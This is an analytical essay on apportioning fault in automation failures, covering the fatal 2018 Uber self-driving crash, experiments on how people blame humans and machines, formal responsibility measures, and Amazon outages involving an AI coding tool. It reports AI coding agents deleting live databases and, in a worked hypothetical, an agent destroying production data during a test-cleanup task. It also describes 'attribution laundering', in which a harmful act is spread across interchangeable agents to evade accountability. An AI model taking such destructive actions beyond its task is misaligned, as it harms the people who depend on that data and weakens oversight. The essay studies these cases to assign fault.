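On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself along a 45 mph road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat, where her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph and killed her.

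Vasquez told the police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere" and that she hadn't seen Herzberg before the collision, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). She told federal investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and her company phone on the passenger seat. She said that just before the crash she had been using the dashboard tablet on which operators reported the car's behaviour.

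The logs contradicted much of this. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) found no sign that she had touched the tablet at that time. A video service's records showed her account streaming a television show from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., which covered the whole drive. The camera facing her filmed her putting a phone at the bottom of the centre console before she set off. She looked down towards that spot for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it.

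"Came out of nowhere" may still have been an honest description of what she saw. Footage from the car's forward-facing camera was misleadingly dark, but it seemed to support her description because Herzberg appears in it only about two seconds before the impact. NTSB investigators who visited at the same time of night found the visibility considerably better than in the footage. A police officer driving the car slowly towards the site could see a colleague with a bicycle at the edge of the road from 637 feet away.

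Vasquez's lawyers later said that the show had been playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat, and that she had been looking at messages from Uber staff on her work phone. This conflicts with what she had told investigators about the tablet and her purse. But the streaming records don't refute it, because they show only that it was playing, not that she was watching it, and the phone in the console was out of the camera's view. She wasn't watching the road on either account, so the difference matters more for Uber's share of the fault. Uber's rules banned phone use, but if it also expected operators to read messages while the car was moving, it helped to cause the distraction. The messaging system's logs might have settled the point.

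The car had detected Herzberg well before Vasquez did.

| Seconds before impact | What the car's system did |
| --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switched between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software classified her as a bicycle, and soon predicted that she would travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | It classified her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her |
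| 1.2 | It classified her as a bicycle in the car's path and began a one-second pause before any emergency braking |
| 0.2 | The pause ended, an alarm sounded, and the system planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Vasquez turned the wheel |

Each time the classification changed, the software ignored Herzberg's earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was walking across the road. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second pause to stop false alarms from causing violent braking. The car did not alert the operator when the pause began. If the car couldn't avoid a crash within its braking limits, it would not brake hard just to reduce the impact.

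Without the pause, the car might have hit Herzberg at about 14 mph instead of 39, by a rough calculation. When the pause began, the car was going 43 mph and was about 73 feet from the point of impact. The police determined that the car could brake at 0.92 g there, enough to stop it from that speed in about 68 feet. The 14 mph estimate assumes that the brakes would have taken 0.2 seconds to respond and then worked at full force.

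Uber had also switched off Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk across the road and found that its system would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed ideal sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, tested the system on a closed course and also found that it avoided a dummy or slowed the car significantly.

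### What each party could have done

Vasquez does badly on all five questions. She had been trained to look out for people crossing outside crosswalks, and she had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself. She could brake or steer at any moment. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding in time to prevent the crash. Uber's rules barred her from using a phone, and anyone could have foreseen the danger of looking away for five seconds at 44 mph.

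Uber's conduct was also poor, and over a longer period. It knew that operators broke the phone rule, because it caught 18 of them between April 2017 and February 2018. It fired nine and retrained nine. It caught that many even though it rarely checked the in-car videos, and usually only after a report. The investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed footage of Vasquez. About five months before the crash, Uber had also begun sending operators out alone instead of in pairs. The division running the tests had no dedicated safety manager. Research had long shown that people are poor at monitoring automation and get worse at noticing failures when failures are rare.

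After the crash, Uber removed the braking pause, went back to two people per car and installed a camera system that warned inattentive operators. It calculated that its newer software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. These changes show that the crash could have been prevented, but they are weaker evidence that Uber was negligent, since a careful company would also make changes after an accident. American courts generally don't accept later repairs as proof of negligence, partly so that companies aren't afraid to make them.

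The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The board's report opens with a notice that it doesn't assign fault, but Insurance Journal headlined its 2019 article *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver*. The article quotes the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, calling the collision "the last link of a long chain" of decisions by an organisation that had not put safety first.

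Arizona prosecutors announced in March 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. According to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article from the Arizona State Law Journal, Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family, and prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide on 15 September 2020. In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

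None of this determined her share of the fault. Endangerment in Arizona means recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury, so her plea did not require a finding that she had caused the death. Because Uber settled, no jury assigned percentages of responsibility to her and the company, whereas the Benavides jury assigned 67% to the driver and 33% to Tesla. The prosecutors' decision about Uber concerned criminal liability, and a company that avoids prosecution may still have been negligent.

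### The moral crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for situations where a human operator takes disproportionate blame for an automated system's failure despite having limited control over it, according to the summary in *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026). She borrowed the term from cars, whose crumple zones absorb the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

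The Tempe crash fits this description in some ways. Uber's engineers suppressed emergency braking and relied on the operator as the backup, and its managers removed the second operator from the car. Prosecutors charged only the remaining operator.

But some operators are negligent, and being the nearest human doesn't excuse them. Vasquez had limited control over the design of the tests, but she had full control over where she looked. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* questions whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly. That is a fair objection to a system that sounds its alarm 0.2 seconds before impact, but a weaker defence for an operator who would have had several seconds to respond if she had been watching.

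One way to separate Vasquez's fault from Uber's is to ask what a careful operator with normal training would have done in her place. Most would probably have looked at the road during the last six seconds, which counts against Vasquez. Many would also have started to lose attention over months of uneventful loops, alone and with almost no supervision. The 18 operators whom Uber caught are evidence of this, and it counts against the company. Both can be at fault, and Vasquez becomes a moral crumple zone only if someone uses her fault to excuse Uber entirely. The criminal cases might lead people to do that, but the NTSB's findings don't support it.

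### How people divide blame

Experiments suggest that people go easier on a machine when a human has also made a mistake, but the size of the effect varies a lot. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine, Bonnefon and colleagues (2020) asked Americans to judge hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Most of the cars had a main driver and a second driver meant to correct mistakes, and either could be a human or a machine. Participants used a 100-point scale to rate how blameworthy each driver was and, in the first three studies, how much each had caused the death.

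When only the second driver made a mistake, by swerving into the pedestrian, participants blamed that driver heavily whether it was human or machine. When a human and a machine shared control and both failed to avoid the pedestrian, participants blamed the human more. In the first study, the humans got average blame ratings of 73 to 78 and the machines got 53 to 57, according to tables in a 2018 preprint by Awad, Levine and colleagues, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*. Having a human in the car reduced the blame people put on the machine, since each machine got about 68 when machines had both roles and made the same mistakes.

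| Study | Participants in the analysis | Material | Extra blame on the human, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 786 | Short hypothetical crashes | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | The same kind of crashes | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | Drivers who could kill one pedestrian or five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | A realistic newspaper article | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000, representative of the US population | The same kind of article | 2.6 |

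The last study is the best guide to what the American public thinks. Its participants still blamed human drivers more, and the difference ran in that direction in 33 of 40 demographic groups, but it was small, at 2.6 points. The study repeated the fourth one with different people, so the realism of the article can't explain why the difference fell from 10.7 points, and the choice of participants may matter a good deal.

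Awad and colleagues concluded that juries would tend to absolve carmakers when both driver and car had made mistakes, and that federal rules might therefore be needed. An effect of 2.6 points is weak evidence for such a strong prediction. The participants also read brief stories alone, whereas jurors hear weeks of evidence and then deliberate. The Benavides jury put most of the responsibility on the driver but still punished Tesla heavily.

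Other research has produced mixed results. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* describes studies in which people blamed humans for crashes even though the automation had limited their ability to intervene. It also describes a study in which participants held manufacturers and the government more responsible when an autonomous vehicle caused a crash than when a human driver did. An analysis of social media comments found that people blamed the automation, the drivers and the publicity around the vehicles.

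An investigator can check for this bias by imagining a person in the machine's place. Suppose a human co-driver in Tempe had seen something in the road for more than five seconds, kept changing her mind about what it was, and then waited another second before braking. If that co-driver would deserve more of the fault than the investigator has given Uber's system and its designers, the investigator should be able to explain why.

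### When two agents send the same command

Legal and formal tests of causation can help divide fault, but less than their precision suggests. Suppose two AI agents in a warehouse each independently tell a machine to start while a worker is inside it. Either command alone would have killed him, so the but-for test implies that neither agent caused his death, as it does for two hunters who each fire a fatal shot.

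The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a graded measure that avoids this result. An agent's degree of responsibility is 1/(1+k), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the agent's action became decisive.

1. For agent A, cancel B's command. A's command now decides whether the worker dies, so k is 1.
2. A's degree of responsibility is 1/(1+1), or one half.
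3. The same reasoning gives B one half.

With five agents sending the command, k would be 4 and each would get one fifth.

*HANSARD*, the proposed design for investigating multi-agent systems, describes the group with a different number, called the residual. This is the harm that removing all the agents would avert, minus the harm that removing each one alone would avert, all divided by the first figure. In the warehouse, removing both agents saves the worker, which counts as 1, while removing either alone saves nobody, which counts as 0. The residual is therefore (1 − 0 − 0) ÷ 1, or 1.

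| Situation | Degrees of responsibility | Residual |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Either command is enough | ½ and ½ | (1 − 0 − 0) ÷ 1 = 1 |
| Only A's command has any effect | 1 and 0 | (1 − 1 − 0) ÷ 1 = 0 |
| The machine starts only if both send it | 1 and 1 | (1 − 1 − 1) ÷ 1 = −1 |

A residual of 1 means that no single agent was decisive and the combination produced the harm. *HANSARD* uses it to detect "attribution laundering", in which someone spreads a harmful act across interchangeable agents so that none of them is a but-for cause. *HANSARD* acknowledges that the residual is uncalibrated. Its related warning signal depends only on how the agents are connected, so ordinary backup systems, which are redundant by design, would also set it off.

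The degrees of responsibility are not percentages of fault. In the last row they add up to 2, and Du and Chen say that such degrees need not sum to one. The Tempe crash resembles that row, as does the San Antonio crash in which neither the driver nor the Ford braked. If timely braking by either would have prevented the death, each failure gets a 1, which is no reason to prefer a 50–50 split of fault to a 90–10 split. The investigator still has to ask what each party owed to other people on the road.

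Du and Chen's system checks whether a party had a duty, whether it breached the duty, whether the breach made a difference, and how much harm followed. When they kept the causal facts fixed and changed only the standard of duty, the finding on who was culpable changed in 69.8% of cases. An investigator should therefore record the standard beside the finding, such as "operators must not use a phone while the car is moving", so that others can dispute it. Investigators should also be able to find that nobody was at fault. In simulated accidents with no culprit, language models acting as judges named a culprit in every run, although the prompt allowed them to answer "NONE".

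Researchers also disagree about which formula to use for assigning blame. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) compared several methods and concluded that none is best, because desirable properties conflict. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) tested definitions of causation in simulations that included a card game. Correcting two problems in a standard definition changed the agents' degrees of responsibility, with the maximum total change ranging from 50% to 112% depending on the method.

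*HANSARD* also cites a 2026 study by Saxena and colleagues in which no formal measure consistently matched human judgement. The measures may not be at fault, since people in the blame experiments rated the same mistake differently depending on whether a human was also in the car. Even so, the mismatch means that nobody should present a formula's output as the share of blame a reasonable person would assign. The formulas are better for finding causes that the but-for test misses.

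### "User error" at Amazon

Companies often assign fault by labeling the failure. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026), a Fortune article, describes a dispute over outages at Amazon. The Financial Times had reported that an outage at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025 came after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own AI coding tool, make changes. Amazon called the outage a "user error". In March 2026, Amazon held a meeting to examine a series of outages on its website and app. Internal documents seen by CNBC and the Financial Times had cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". According to CNBC, someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting.

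Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that the cause was unrelated to AI. It said its systems had "allowed an engineering team user error to have broader impact" than they should have.

An incident can be both "AI-assisted" and the result of "user error". An engineer might give a coding tool too much access, the tool might make a bad change, and the company's safeguards might then fail to contain it. "AI-assisted" describes how someone made the change and "user error" attributes fault to a person, but neither term establishes what went wrong. Amazon also blames its own systems in its statement, which is partly an admission of fault as the deployer.

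Amazon employed the engineers and, in the December case, had also developed the tool. Customers who lost service would have little reason to care which part of the company was at fault. The engineers would care because "user error" could end up in a performance review, and Amazon's sales staff would care because that label protects the product's reputation. Amazon therefore had an interest in the label, though it could still be correct.

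The deletion from the document is weak evidence by itself. Someone may have removed an embarrassing fact, or corrected a claim that mistakenly described one incident as a trend. An investigator would ask for every draft, find out who made the edit and why, and compare the text before and after the edit with the tool's logs and permissions.

Users can be too quick to accept blame as well. Nolan also describes Alexey Grigorev, an engineer whose coding agent deleted the live database behind his website after a setup mistake on a new laptop. He wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and had removed safety checks by letting it carry out the changes from start to finish. His admission is good evidence of how he set up the work, but it can't show that the agent's developer had done enough, because he probably didn't know what the developer had tested or which complaints it had received.

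### One deletion, two findings

It is easiest to see how the facts affect fault when everything else stays the same. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to tidy up a test environment, and the agent deletes her company's live customer database. Her employer had given the agent a credential that worked on both. The developer had promised in its manual that the agent would ask before deleting anything. The hosting company carried out the deletion at once, whereas one of the two deletion routes in the PocketOS case offered a delay.

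In the first finding, the agent showed her a request that named the live database and warned that the deletion was permanent. The request stayed on the screen for 20 seconds, and she clicked "yes". In the second, she never saw a request. That morning she had clicked "don't ask again" for a command that listed files, and a bug made the software treat that click as permission for the deletion and record it as "approved".

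The percentages below are illustrative judgements, and another careful investigator might choose different ones.

| Party | She approved the named deletion | She never saw the request | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User (operator) | 45% | 5% | Whether she knew about the deletion and could stop it |
| Employer (deployer) | 30% | 30% | It gave the agent access to live data that the task didn't need |
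| Agent's developer | 10% | 50% | Whether its software kept the promise to ask |
| Hosting company (tool supplier) | 15% | 15% | It allowed an instant, permanent deletion |

Under the first finding, the user knew what would happen and had enough time to refuse. Her share is still below half because the employer could have made the mistake impossible months earlier. The developer keeps a small share because its agent proposed deleting live data during a task about test data. Under the second finding, the user didn't know about the deletion and couldn't have stopped it, and the developer had broken a promise that she and her employer relied on. The shares of the employer and the hosting company stay the same because neither finding changes what they did.

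Smaller facts would also change the shares. If the request in the first finding had contained only "run cleanup.py", the user's share might fall to 15%, and most of the difference would go to the developer. If the "don't ask again" button in the second finding had been clearly labeled as covering every command, including deletions, her share might rise to 20%. If the developer had already received complaints about the bug, its share should rise because it could have foreseen the harm.

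These are shares of fault. The damages may be divided differently, because an employer usually has to pay outsiders for harm its staff cause at work, and a developer's contract may cap what its customers can recover.

When the investigator can't establish which finding is true, averaging them gives a poor finding about the user. With the 62% probability from the earlier example, her share would be 0.62 × 45% + 0.38 × 5%, or about 30%, but she deserves 45% on one version of events and 5% on the other. The average might be a sensible figure for negotiating a settlement. A civil court would normally decide first whether she had approved the deletion, and then divide the fault on that basis. A workplace investigator who has to leave the point undetermined should report both columns and shouldn't discipline her as though the first were established. The employer can restrict the agent's credential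 straight away, because its own share is 30% in either case.
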